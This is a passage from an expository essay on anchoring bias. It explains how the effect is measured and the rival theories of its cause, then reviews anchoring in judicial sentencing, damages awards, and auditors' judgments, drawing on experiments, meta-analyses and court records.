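# Anchoring in expert judgment: from sentencing and diagnosis to machine threat scores

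## What anchoring is, how it is measured and what may cause it

Anchoring is the tendency of a judgment to shift toward a number or first suggestion that came before it. When someone hears a figure, called the anchor, and then estimates a price, a length or a probability, the estimate is closer to the anchor than it would have been otherwise. Psychologists have studied the effect for about fifty years and can produce it fairly reliably in the laboratory, but they still disagree about what causes it.

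The best-known demonstration of anchoring comes from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), an article by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on the rules of thumb people use when they judge uncertain things. An experimenter spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations countries that were African was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage themselves. The median estimate was 25 among those who got 10 and 45 among those who got 65, although they had no reason to think the wheel's number was related to the answer.

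### Measuring the pull

The anchoring index measures the size of the effect as the difference between the average estimates of the high-anchor and low-anchor groups, divided by the difference between the two anchors. An index of 0 means that the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means that the average estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. For the wheel, using medians as the averages, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36.

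The anchoring index is the difference between two groups' mean estimates divided by the difference between their anchors, so it does not show how close the estimates were to the anchors. *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, a review by Chapman and Johnson (2000), describes a study in which Kahneman and Jack Knetsch asked some Toronto residents whether they would pay $25 to clean up certain lakes, and others whether they would pay $200. The residents then estimated what the average person in the city would contribute. The mean estimates were $14 and $36, which gives an index of 22/175, or about 0.13, even though $14 is below both anchors.

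Most experiments copy Tversky and Kahneman's two questions, which ask people to compare a quantity with the anchor and then estimate it. The comparison makes sure that people attend to the anchor, but anchoring can occur without it as long as people attend to the number. Chapman and Johnson cite work by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, who skipped the comparison and had people do arithmetic with large numbers before estimating how common cancer is. Five pages of arithmetic raised the estimates, but one page did not.

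A control group that sees no anchor shows what people would have estimated anyway, so researchers can tell whether the high anchor pulled harder than the low one. The 1974 article gives medians only for the anchored groups, so researchers can't make this comparison for the wheel. A control group also helps researchers choose the anchors. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed running the control group first, as a calibration group, and setting the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of its answers. Researchers can then convert each anchored estimate into a percentile of the calibration group's answers. This puts different questions on the same scale, such as the height of the tallest redwood and the top speed of a house cat, two of the questions they used, so the results can be pooled.

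Chapman and Johnson divide estimation into three steps. A person retrieves facts about the thing being estimated, combines them into a judgment, and then expresses the judgment on a scale such as metres or dollars. An anchor could affect any of these steps. Which step it affects matters because a remedy aimed at the last one will do nothing if the anchor has already shaped which facts came to mind.

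### Insufficient adjustment

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor, move away from it and stop too soon. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later explained when people stop. Someone asked at what temperature vodka freezes might start from 0°C, the freezing point of water, realize that this is implausible for vodka, and adjust it step by step until they reach a plausible value. Because plausible values form a range around the truth, people stop near the end of the range nearest their anchor.

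As the vodka example shows, people can supply their own starting point. When people name limits that should contain the true value 98 percent of the time, the value falls outside them in about 30 percent of cases. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman attribute these overly narrow ranges to anchoring, because people start from their best guess and don't move far enough from it.

One prediction is that anchors should have a larger effect on questions where more answers seem plausible, and George Quattrone and colleagues found this in 1981. Lee and Morewedge (2021) separate the width of the plausible range from the share of it that a person fails to cross. Suppose answers from 20 to 40 percent seem plausible, and people move only halfway from the near edge to the middle. They will say 25 after a low anchor and 35 after a high one. If the range widens to 10 to 50 percent, the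 same halfway correction gives answers of 20 and 40. The gap between the answers doubles, although the bias relative to the range is the same. A large anchoring effect may therefore reflect people's uncertainty about the answer more than poor reasoning.

Results with extreme anchors also fit the idea that people adjust from an anchor and stop at the edge of the range they find plausible. If they do, it shouldn't matter much how far outside that range they start. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler asked people when Einstein first visited the United States, and the absurd anchors 1215 and 1992 had effects as large as those of 1905 and 1939.

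A second prediction is that time pressure should strengthen anchoring, because people who adjust in steps and have to stop early should end up closer to the anchor. Earlier tests had given mixed results, and none was preregistered, meaning that the researchers had not fixed their hypothesis and analysis in advance. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) reports four preregistered studies with 898 people in all, and time pressure did not strengthen anchoring in any of them. The pooled correlation between time pressure and the size of the effect was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086.

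The four studies don't deserve equal weight. In one, 290 people marked distances between cities on a line, with between 4 and 22 seconds for each, and their answers moved away from the anchors, with high anchors producing lower estimates. In another, 60 of a planned 100 people chose between two possible counts of the letter "b" in a grid, and no anchoring appeared. Studies that don't find anchoring can't tell us much about whether haste makes it stronger.

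That leaves two studies in which anchoring was strong. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers, and half of them had only two minutes for the whole list. The gap between high-anchor and low-anchor rivers was 1,629 km under time pressure and 1,507 km without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The time limit halved the median time taken, but the two groups gave similar answers to the question the researchers had chosen in advance as their check ("I hurried up"). In the second study, 368 people answered three of the Jacowitz and Kahneman questions. Those with a seven-second limit took 4.2 seconds on average, against 9.9 for the rest, and the anchors affected both groups equally. This is the cleanest of the four studies, though the researchers dropped 52 people who missed the limit, which leaves the quicker ones in the hurried group.

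Röseler and colleagues conclude that researchers should discard the model in its current form. They would keep the idea of adjustment but assume that people can move back and forth, overshooting and returning, instead of moving in only one direction. Their four studies are good evidence against slow, one-way adjustment away from the anchor, but weaker evidence against the idea that people stop at the near edge of the range they find plausible, since none of the studies measured that range. People may also adjust too little because a large adjustment looks extreme, as Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons propose in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018).

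### Selective accessibility

Strack and Mussweiler attribute anchoring to what people retrieve from memory. On their account, someone asked whether the Eiffel Tower is taller or shorter than 800 metres tests the idea that it is 800 metres tall. This brings to mind facts that fit, such as that it towers over Paris and can be seen from miles away. When the person then has to estimate the height, those facts are the easiest to recall.

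If this is right, the content of the comparison should matter as well as the number. Strack and Mussweiler had people compare the height or width of the Brandenburg Gate with a figure in metres, then estimate its height or width. The anchor had a much stronger effect when both questions concerned the same dimension. The effect should also last as long as the facts stay easy to recall, and Mussweiler still found it a week later. The theory also predicts that the effect should not appear if the estimate would bring the same facts to mind without the comparison. Bahník and Strack (2016) found support for this in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*.

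More direct tests have not supported the selective accessibility theory. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory* (2019), Harris, Blower and colleagues repeated a test from Mussweiler and Strack's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge* four times, because its result should show selective accessibility at work. They then ran a fifth experiment with a different method. None of the five gave evidence for the theory. Štěpán Bahník, the co-author of the favourable 2016 paper, later asked people to name an example of the target's category straight after the comparison. According to the theory, the examples should have matched the anchor, but they did not (*Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*).

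Röseler and colleagues regard the theory as falsified, which seems a little strong. Harris and colleagues themselves warn that some of the earlier tests had a weak theoretical basis, which makes those tests weaker evidence both for and against the theory. But the theory has lost much of the evidence that was specific to it, and what remains, such as the week-long delay, is compatible with other accounts.

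### Scale distortion

Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon argue that anchoring happens at the last step of a judgment, when a person turns an impression into a number. In their account, the anchor changes how people use the scale without changing their beliefs. For example, someone might ordinarily think 1,000 pounds is a reasonable weight for a giraffe. After they consider a small weight, 1,000 pounds feels like a lot, so they give a lower figure even though they imagine the same animal.

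It follows that the object in the comparison should hardly matter, and Mochon and Frederick found that people's estimates of a camera's price shifted by about as much when they had first compared the anchor with the price of a GPS device instead of with the camera's. The effect should also be limited to answers on the same scale as the anchor. The Toronto study supports this. When Kahneman and Knetsch asked other residents what percentage of people would pay $100, the dollar anchors made no reliable difference (24 against 29 percent).

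Two findings count against the account. One is the Brandenburg Gate result, since height and width are both measured in metres. The other is an experiment in Bahník's *Anchoring without scale distortion* (2021), which reasons that a distorted scale should be distorted again as soon as someone uses it for something else. Bahník had 512 people in Prague compare the sizes of thirteen objects, among them the Eiffel Tower and a football field, with random numbers of metres from an on-screen slot machine. Only after all thirteen comparisons did they estimate the sizes, in the same order, so twelve other questions in metres came between each anchor and its estimate. Even so, moving from the lowest possible anchor to the highest raised estimates by about 234 metres, an anchoring index of roughly 0.23. According to the account, the estimate a person had just given should have mattered most, but its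 effect was about a seventh as large and was not reliable across objects.

Bahník allows that scale distortion could still hold if people recalled the old anchors. He also thinks it best explains a different effect, in which an estimate of one object shifts the next estimate of another. In *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring*, Harris and Maarten Speekenbrink found that an anchor on one scale can also affect an estimate on another under certain conditions. So scale distortion may well be real without being the main cause of anchoring in the two-question procedure.

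### Reading meaning into the number

The last explanation relies only on ordinary assumptions about conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people in conversation assume that what others tell them is relevant. A participant who hears a number from an experimenter may therefore think it is there for a reason and treat it as a hint. If so, anchoring should be stronger when the source of the number is more credible and disappear when people know the number is random.

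Support is mixed for the idea that anchors work because people think they are informative. Chapman and Johnson compared people who thought a random anchor informative with people who did not. Those who thought it informative moved further toward it in one experiment and less in another. Weak effects from plainly random numbers would also fit the idea, and Collins cites such a case in *Replicating anchoring effects*. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated a famous study in which a random number had changed what people would pay for ordinary goods. They found very weak anchoring for the goods and none for lotteries.

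Anchors set by a wheel of fortune are the obvious evidence against the idea that people move toward an anchor because they take it to be informative. Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker went further and built anchors from people's own telephone numbers before asking them in what year Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe, and the anchors still had an effect. In both of Chapman and Johnson's experiments, even participants who called the anchor uninformative moved toward it. A defender of the idea can reply that participants never get to inspect the wheel, and Bahník concedes the same about his slot machine, but distrust of the apparatus seems unlikely to explain all of these results. The idea is probably strongest outside the laboratory, where a number usually does come from someone who means something by it.

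### When moving toward a number is a mistake

A number from a wheel is an irrelevant anchor because it carries no information about the quantity being judged, so any movement toward it is an error. Most numbers professionals meet at work are informative anchors. Chapman and Johnson give the example of someone who inherits an antique chair and remembers what a dealer charged for a very similar one. Starting from that price and adjusting for the difference in condition is a sensible way to value the chair. The estimate will be wrong if the remembered chair carried the designer's signature and the owner doesn't allow for that.

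How far a person should move toward someone else's figure depends on how accurate each figure is likely to be. Suppose an appraiser values a chair at $400 and knows that her valuations are typically off by about $100. A dealer, whose figures are typically off by $200, says $600. If their errors are independent, the standard statistical rule weights each figure by one over its squared typical error. That gives the dealer's figure a fifth of the weight, so the appraiser should move to $440. If she says $520, then $40 of her movement was warranted and $80 was not. Staying at $400 would also be a mistake, because she would be ignoring evidence. In studies of advice-taking, people typically give other people's figures less weight than they should.

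The same arithmetic changes how to read an anchoring index. Suppose half of a group of such appraisers hear $600 from the dealer and half hear $300. Perfect reasoners would answer $440 and $380, so their index would be 60/300, or 0.2. The benchmark for an anchor is therefore the weight that its information deserves, which is zero only if the anchor is irrelevant. The experimenter may have made up both figures, but the appraisers don't know this, so it is reasonable for them to give the dealer's figure some weight.

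In real work hardly anyone knows how much weight a piece of information deserves, so many experiments use anchors that deserve none, such as wheel spins and telephone numbers. Another method is to keep the information the same and change only its order. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the first group and 512 for the second (the correct answer is 40,320). Since the numbers were the same, at least one group gave too much weight to the first few. Researchers call this an order effect, and they call it primacy when the early items have more influence, as they did here.

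### Neighbouring errors

The term "anchoring" is also used for an error that involves no numerical anchor. In diagnostic anchoring, a person settles on a first category or diagnosis and then gives later evidence too little weight. A mechanic shows numerical anchoring if a customer tells him that a friend paid $900 for a similar repair and his quote rises toward $900. He shows diagnostic anchoring if he hears the engine fail to turn over, decides that the battery is dead, then measures a healthy voltage and blames the meter. His diagnosis isn't on a numerical scale, so nobody can compute an anchoring index for it. One can only ask whether he would have interpreted the voltage differently if he had seen it first.

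Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief one already holds, and to interpret evidence in its favor, wherever the belief came from. For example, a mechanic who has blamed batteries for twenty years might test the battery but never the alternator. Confirmation bias often accompanies diagnostic anchoring, but the belief need not be a first impression of the case at hand.

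The term automation bias is used when the advice comes from a machine. For example, a diagnostic computer reports a faulty sensor, and a mechanic replaces it even though he has just tested it and found that it works. This is automation bias because he had evidence against the computer's report. If he had tested nothing, thought a sensor fault 30 percent likely, and moved to 50 percent when the computer gave 70, he would have been moving toward an informative anchor. Whether he moved too far would depend on how often the computer is right.

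## Judges: prosecutors' demands and irrelevant numbers

A judge has to turn a description of a crime into a sentence of a certain length, usually just after hearing other people propose one. At the end of a German criminal trial, the prosecutor asks for a specific sentence, the defence lawyer asks for a lower one or an acquittal, and the judge then decides. The psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack ran the best-known experiments on anchoring in criminal sentencing with legal professionals in Germany.

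Judges who read the same file can disagree a great deal. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006), a review of this research, describes two files that the group wrote with the help of legal experts. Judges' decisions ranged from acquittal to fifteen months in prison for the shoplifting file, and from acquittal to five and a half years for the rape file. The judges called the files realistic and complete, so missing information probably doesn't explain the spread. When so many answers are defensible, a suggested number has a lot of room to influence the decision.

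### A prosecutor's demand and a student's

In *Sentencing Under Uncertainty* (2001), Englich and Mussweiler had judges read a rape case, learn what sentence the prosecution wanted and then choose a sentence themselves. One of their experiments used 19 young trial judges with an average of 9.34 months' experience, according to the teaching website InThinking. Judges who heard a higher demand gave longer sentences. The sample was small, and judges have some reason to take the demand seriously, since a prosecutor is a trained lawyer who knows the case.

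In another experiment, a computer-science student instead of a legal expert played the prosecutor, and asked some judges for a 34-month sentence and others for 12 months. The judges had more than 15 years of experience on average. Those who heard the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer, as Mussweiler, Englich and Strack report in *Anchoring effect*, a textbook chapter. Dividing this difference by the 22 months between the demands gives an anchoring index of about 0.36, the same as for Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune.

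A first-year student's opinion about sentencing deserves almost no weight, so nearly all of this movement looks like error. But a judge could have suspected that the experimenters had chosen the student's figure for a reason. Englich allows a slight possibility that it mattered who made the demand, and the next experiments were designed to rule this out.

### A journalist's question and loaded dice

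*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) reports four studies with anchors that should have had no bearing on the sentence. In Study 1, a journalist telephoned during a break in the rape trial and asked whether the sentence would be higher or lower than either one or three years. Participants asked about three years gave longer sentences. The source is legally irrelevant, since a judge shouldn't sentence by what reporters ask, but the number may be informative, because a court reporter may know roughly what sentence such crimes usually get.

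Study 2 removed this doubt by telling participants that the prosecutor's demand was randomly generated and reflected no legal expertise. The researchers recruited practising judges and prosecutors, with an average of thirteen years' experience, at an educational conference. The participants read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time, along with the relevant passages of the penal code. The file gave a demand of either three or nine months on probation. Participants first judged whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and then sentenced the woman. Those who saw nine months gave higher sentences than those who saw three.

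Some participants may not have believed that the figure was random, so in Study 3 each participant threw a pair of dice and wrote the result on the questionnaire as the prosecutor's demand. The researchers had loaded the dice so that every throw came to three or nine. The higher number again led to higher sentences. The participants were junior lawyers with some initial experience of criminal cases, although people often describe Study 3 as a study of experienced judges.

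The gap was about three months. The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?* gives rounded averages of 5 and 8 for the low and high throws (it calls the units years and the participants judges, but the sentences were in months and the participants were junior lawyers). These averages give

(8 − 5) / (9 − 3) = 0.5.

With numbers this small, rounding means the true gap could be anywhere from two to four months, so the index lies between about a third and two thirds. Even the bottom of that range is close to the index for the computer-science student, and here the correct index is zero.

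After sentencing, the researchers asked participants whether the number they had thrown was relevant to their decision, and 79 percent said no. The other 21 percent seems high for a dice roll. Englich suggests that, since the question came last, these participants may have noticed the influence afterward and didn't necessarily think the dice should count.

Studies 2 and 3 had no control group, so they can't show whether the nine-month number made people harsher, the three-month number made them more lenient, or both. That leaves open whether defendants get sentences that are too long or too short, but it doesn't affect the main finding that identical cases got different sentences because of a number everyone could see was arbitrary.

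A larger worry is that participants had to say whether the demand was too high or too low, which no real judge has to do. In a 2005 study by Englich, a spectator shouted that the judge should either give the defendant five years or set him free. The shouting shifted sentences, but Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, point out that anchoring in that research could disappear when participants didn't have to evaluate the demand. They also cite a 2015 paper by Andreas Glöckner and Englich in which relevant anchors had an effect but clearly irrelevant ones did not. So the dice result probably shows what can happen when a lawyer has to consider a random number as a possible sentence, and is weaker evidence that a number the lawyer merely overheard would have the same effect.

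Study 4 examined how the anchor affects people's thoughts. Legal experts again threw dice to set the demand and compared the woman's proper sentence with it. Before giving their own sentence, they sorted words on a screen, pressing one key for incriminating arguments in the shoplifting case and another for exculpatory ones. Those who had thrown the high number sorted the incriminating words much faster than those who had thrown the low one. The researchers took this as evidence for the selective accessibility theory.

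This test is more relevant to law than most because it used arguments that a judge would weigh. But faster sorting shows only that the incriminating arguments were easier to bring to mind, not that they produced the longer sentences. The theory has also failed several direct tests outside the law, so it is hard to rely on a single favourable result.

Experience didn't reduce the effect of anchors in the German studies. The only reliable difference was that lawyers experienced in criminal cases felt surer of their decisions, but their confidence was unrelated to how far the anchor had moved them.

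### The defence lawyer's answer

*The Last Word in Court* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2005) tested in two steps whether the defence lawyer's reply at trial offsets some of the influence of the prosecutor's demand. In the first step, defence attorneys read the rape case with a prosecutor's demand of either 12 or 34 months and made their own recommendations. These ranged from acquittal to 30 months and were higher on average when the prosecutor had asked for more.

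The researchers then gave each of these recommendations, along with the prosecutor's demand that had preceded it, to a judge or prosecutor from another group, who played the trial judge. Sentences ranged from six months on probation to forty-eight months in prison, and again rose with the prosecutor's demand. The demand had most of its effect by influencing the defence lawyer's recommendation, which then influenced the judge.

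Defence lawyers might raise their own demand as a tactic, because asking for six months after the prosecutor has asked for thirty-four risks looking unserious. But when the researchers asked about tactics, none of the attorneys reported adapting to the prosecutor. They said they had tried to counter the prosecution, get the lowest possible sentence or keep the client on probation. People don't always know why they chose a number, but they would usually know about a deliberate tactic. A more serious limit of the study is that the attorneys saw the case and the demand within minutes of each other. A lawyer who has prepared a client's defence for months would normally have a figure in mind before the prosecutor makes a demand.

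German law gives the defence the last word, but Englich concluded that this may hurt the defendant. In further experiments with Viola Rost, she kept both demands the same and changed only which came first. Judges gave lower sentences when the defence went first. In a version with the shoplifting case, the defence always asked for one month and the prosecutor for three or nine. The prosecutor's demand affected the sentence only when it came first.

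### Two demands, in either order

The experiments by Englich and Rost existed only as an unpublished manuscript when Imhoff and Nickolaus put the question to a larger, preregistered test. They gave 475 German law students a manslaughter file with police and medical reports, witness statements and both closing speeches. The defendant had found his partner kissing another man in a bar and killed him with a blow from a bottle. German law allows a wide range of sentences for this crime, so the demands could differ widely and still be plausible. Nobody had to say whether a demand was too high or too low. Half of the students read the prosecution's demand first and half read the defence's first, and they gave these average sentences, in months:

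| Prosecution's demand | Defence's demand | Sentence, prosecution first | Sentence, defence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

When the prosecution asked for 48 months more, the sentence rose by about 14 months, and when the defence asked for 48 months less, it fell by about 17 or 18. The anchoring index was therefore roughly 0.3 for the prosecution and a little over 0.35 for the defence. The order of the demands made almost no difference. In the last row, where it should have mattered most, the students were if anything slightly harsher when the defence went first. With about 80 students in each group, the data rule out an advantage for the prosecution of more than about eight months, but not a smaller one.

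The students could turn back to the earlier page, which may have weakened any order effect. Imhoff and Nickolaus reply that real judges take notes and have both demands in front of them when they decide. That seems to me an accurate description of a courtroom, and their study deserves more weight than the earlier ones on the question of order, although it used students.

The students' sentences also varied more when the demands were further apart. When the demands were 30 months apart, the standard deviation was 14 months with the prosecution first and 21 with the defence first. When they were 126 months apart, it was 31 and 28, although the average sentence hardly changed. Imhoff and Nickolaus infer that some students adjusted from the high demand and others from the low one, and that nobody averaged the two. The spread doesn't quite establish this, because it would also grow if everyone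 combined both demands but weighted them differently. Either way, a defendant faces a less predictable sentence when the prosecutor's and defence lawyer's demands are far apart.

Some of this influence may not be bias. Both demands came from trained lawyers who knew the case, and Imhoff and Nickolaus accept that a judge could reasonably treat them as evidence about the right sentence. Judges differ so much over the same file that they should probably give another lawyer's opinion some weight. If a prosecutor were as accurate as the judge and made errors independent of the judge's, the usual weighting rule would give the prosecutor's figure half the weight. Prosecutors lean toward severity, but a judge who knows this can allow for it. An anchoring index of 0.3 for a prosecutor's demand is therefore much less worrying than a similar index for a roll of dice.

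### American judges and damages

Civil damages are even less constrained than prison terms, which have a minimum and a maximum set by the criminal code. There is no natural scale for converting pain into money. In a 1998 model of how juries punish companies, Kahneman and colleagues proposed that jurors largely agree on how outrageous the conduct was and how severely to punish it, but disagree on the dollar amount. If so, an anchor would have most of its effect when jurors translate the severity of the punishment into dollars.

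The evidence on plaintiffs' claims only partly fits the idea that an anchor changes how people use the dollar scale. In 1996, Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein found that students acting as jurors gave larger awards when the plaintiff claimed more, though they didn't think the plaintiff was more badly hurt. But larger claims also made them think it more likely that the defendant had caused the injury, which a change in how they used the scale wouldn't explain.

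Jeffrey Rachlinski and Chris Guthrie, two law professors, and Andrew Wistrich, a federal magistrate judge, have tested sitting judges on invented cases. In one of their early experiments, the defendant moved to dismiss an injury suit because it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that kind of case in federal court. The motion had no merit, since the plaintiff's injuries were plainly worth far more. The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges*, an article on an Australian legal website, reports that judges who had to rule on the motion nevertheless awarded 29 percent less than judges who did not. Because some judges saw no motion, this experiment, unlike the dice study, could show that the low number pulled awards down.

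The three researchers also found that a number in evidence the judges had to disregard could influence their awards. This is a harder problem for the legal system than the influence of a random number, because courts rely on judges to hear inadmissible evidence, exclude it and decide as if they hadn't heard it.

*Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) reports later experiments with more than six hundred trial judges in three countries. Judges awarded more compensation when they learned that the law capped such awards. A cap lowers awards that would have exceeded it, but in smaller cases it seems to work as a high anchor. Judges' awards also changed when a plaintiff mentioned an award from a television court show. Their sentences varied with the order in which they saw the criminal cases, and were shorter when they sentenced in months instead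 of years.

A cap might carry a little information, for example about what legislators regard as a very large award. The television award carries much less. Rachlinski and colleagues conclude from results like these that judges construct a number as they go, from whatever is at hand. Legal systems tend to assume instead that each case has a correct sentence or award, which judges measure with some error, as an intelligence test measures ability. If Rachlinski and colleagues are right, training judges to share the same values would not make their numbers agree, because the numbers would still depend on what each judge had just heard.

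That conclusion goes further than the experiments require. All of the cases were hypothetical, and the judges had less time than in a real case, no parties in front of them and no prospect of appeal. Anchoring would also occur if judges had stable opinions with a wide margin of error. But the conclusion is a reasonable explanation of why such different numbers, from a statutory cap to a television show, all have an effect.

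### The size of the effect across studies

Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (2021), combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants, which gave 93 separate estimates of the effect. They express the effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. They separated studies that had a control group from studies that didn't:

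| Studies | *d* | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| With a control group | 0.58 | 0.44 to 0.73 |
| Without a control group | 0.91 | 0.69 to 1.12 |

If the answers follow a normal curve, a *d* of 0.58 means that about 72 percent of the people who saw a high anchor would answer above the average of those who saw none. The figure is larger for studies without a control group, as expected, because they compare people pulled up with people pulled down, so it doesn't measure the effect of a single number on a single judge.

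Both figures are probably too high. Bystranowski and colleagues found some evidence of publication bias, meaning that studies with weak or no effects were less likely to be published. Many participants in these studies were students or members of the public. Bystranowski and colleagues also found preliminary signs that legal expertise and the relevance of the anchor change the size of the effect, but they treat these as open questions.

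### From the laboratory to real courts

Court records show that the sentences prosecutors ask for and the sentences judges give are closely related. Englich cites two analyses, one by Martin and Alonso in 1997 and one from *The Last Word in Court*. She also cites Mandeep Dhami, who found in 2003 that bail decisions depended on whether the prosecution asked for conditions or opposed bail. Ebbe Ebbesen and Vladimir Konečni found that sentences in a California felony court followed the probation officer's recommendation.

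None of this shows how much of the relation is anchoring. Suppose a prosecutor asks for 12 months for one burglary and 24 for another in which the burglar injured the householder. A judge might give 10 months and 20, and might have given the same sentences without hearing either demand. The records would then show a perfect relation between demand and sentence even though the demands had no influence. Statistical controls can adjust only for recorded features of a case, and prosecutors see much that the records leave out. Prosecutors may also learn what a particular judge tends to give and ask for something close to it, so that the judge influences the demand. The same problem arises with the computed risk scores that some bail judges now see.

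To isolate the effect of the number, a researcher would need demands that differ for reasons unrelated to the case. For example, if a court assigned cases at random to strict and lenient prosecutors, similar cases would come with different demands. But a strict prosecutor might also present the evidence differently, so the number might not be the only difference.

Judges' preference for certain numbers may also limit how an anchor can work. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2020), in *Criminal sentencing by preferred numbers*, examined a year of sentences in England and Wales and in New South Wales and found that a few favourite numbers accounted for more than 90 percent of them. A judge who chooses among, say, six, nine and twelve months can't move from nine to nine and a half. An anchor would either leave the sentence unchanged or move it by a whole step, so a modest average effect could reflect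 no change for most defendants and a large one for a few.

The working paper *Judicial Scarring* (Srinivasan, 2023) examines whether one sentence influences the next, using 117,915 felony sentencing decisions by 56 judges in Cook County, Illinois, from March 2011 to December 2022. Srinivasan identified cases in which a judge sentenced someone for first-degree murder after at least 100 days without doing so, and compared these judges with others in the same courthouse who sentenced no murderer around that time. Adjusted for the defendant's age, race, sex and class of charge, the two groups' sentences were almost the same beforehand. In the ten days after the murder sentencing, the judges who had handled it gave other defendants sentences 97 days longer, about 13 percent of the average.

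A murder could easily have had the opposite effect by making an ordinary robbery look mild, as some laboratory work had found. The increase was 186 days larger for defendants of the same race as the murderer, and it shrank over the following weeks. Srinivasan estimates that about 6 percent of defendants come before a judge within ten days of a murder sentencing.

There are reasons for caution about the 97-day estimate. Judges who had just sentenced a murderer also had a slightly higher share of defendants with serious charges, by about 2 percentage points. Srinivasan adjusts for the charge but can't rule out that the cases were also worse in ways the data don't record, for instance because judges put off difficult cases until the murder was out of the way. The paper calculates uncertainty as if each sentence were independent, but a murder affects all of a judge's defendants in those ten days,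 and there are only 56 judges, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than reported. The average also counts probation as zero days in prison, so part of the 97 days could come from judges sending more people to prison rather than from longer terms.

Srinivasan calls the effect anchoring-like and says that the data can't exclude other explanations. A judge who has spent days on a murder has heard a large number, but has also seen photographs and met the victim's family, and may be angrier or more worried about violent crime afterward. If the number alone were responsible, it would be a weak anchor. First-degree murder carries at least 20 years in Illinois, or 7,300 days, and the average sentence for the other felonies was 756 days. A shift of 97 days is about 1.5 percent of the difference, compared with 30 percent or more for demands in the German experiments.

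## Auditors: the client's figure and last year's file

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are fairly stated. The company has already recorded the figures, so the first number the auditor sees is often the one she is testing. A judge who hears a prosecutor's demand, by contrast, still has to produce a sentence.

Auditors often test a balance with an analytical procedure. Pike, Curtis and Chui describe the steps in *How does an initial expectation bias influence auditors' application and performance of analytical procedures?* (2013). The auditor first uses what she knows about the client, its industry and the economy to estimate what the balance should be, then compares her estimate with the client's figure. If the two are close, she accepts the balance. If the gap is material, meaning large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts, she lists possible causes,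 gathers evidence on each and decides whether the balance needs correcting.

The comparison is useful only if the expectation comes from somewhere other than the figure being tested. If an auditor sees $20 million, adjusts it to $19.8 million and then notes that the two figures agree, the reasoning is circular.

### Fraud rates and audit samples

In some of the early experiments, auditors judged something other than a client's balance. Joyce and Biddle (1981), in *Anchoring and adjustment in probabilistic inference in auditing*, tested whether auditors handle uncertain evidence in line with probability theory. Collins, in *Heuristics in corporate decision making*, describes one of their experiments, which used Tversky and Kahneman's two questions. Some auditors said whether significant executive fraud occurred at more or fewer than 10 of every 1,000 companies audited by the largest accounting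 firms. Others answered the same question with 200 in place of 10. Both groups then estimated the rate, and the first group's estimates were about a third of the second group's.

A threefold difference between the estimates can still give a modest anchoring index here, because the anchors were so far apart. If the averages had been 15 and 45 per 1,000, the index would have been 30/190, or about 0.16. The question is also easy to anchor, since many frauds are never discovered and nobody knows the true rate. Max Bazerman, a Harvard professor who uses a version of the question in his classes, reports in *Judgment and Decision Making* that most people think 10 is too low and 200 too high. His students who see the low anchor give answers about half as large as those who see the high one, and most people say that the number did not affect them.

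Auditors also have to draw conclusions from samples. They might check whether a manager approved each of 60 payments, then judge how likely it is that the control fails too often to rely on. In *Mitigating the Consequences of Anchoring in Auditor Judgments*, Kinney and Uecker (1982) gave tasks like this to audit seniors, who run audits from day to day, and the results were consistent with anchoring. They also presented a procedure for reducing the error, and a task force of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants used the results when it wrote a standard on audit sampling.

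Kinney and Uecker suggested that an auditor evaluating a sample starts from even odds. Butler (1986), in *Anchoring in the Judgmental Evaluation of Audit Samples*, compared this with other possible starting points, such as the highest error rate the auditor could tolerate. Experienced auditors did anchor, but apparently on a risk of 5 to 10 percent that they supplied themselves, not on even odds or a value stated in the problem.

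It matters which starting point auditors use, because the two lead to opposite mistakes. Suppose an auditor can tolerate a failure rate of 5 percent and finds one failure among 60 payments. If the true rate were 5 percent, the chance of finding one failure or none would be

0.95⁶⁰ + 60 × 0.05 × 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.19.

An auditor who starts at 50 percent and adjusts too little will overstate this risk and test more than she needs to, while one who starts at 5 or 10 percent will understate it and may rely on a control that doesn't work. The low starting point does little harm if the sample is clean, since the chance of finding no failures is about 5 percent.

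Butler's result suggests that professional training can supply an anchor. Morris (1993), in *Analysis of Auditors' Perceptions and Over-reliance on Negative Information*, reached a similar conclusion from a laboratory experiment in which auditors showed a negative internal anchor and students showed none. The experiments with realistic balances suggest that auditors often don't resist a client's optimistic figure, even if they start from suspicion.

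### The client's balance

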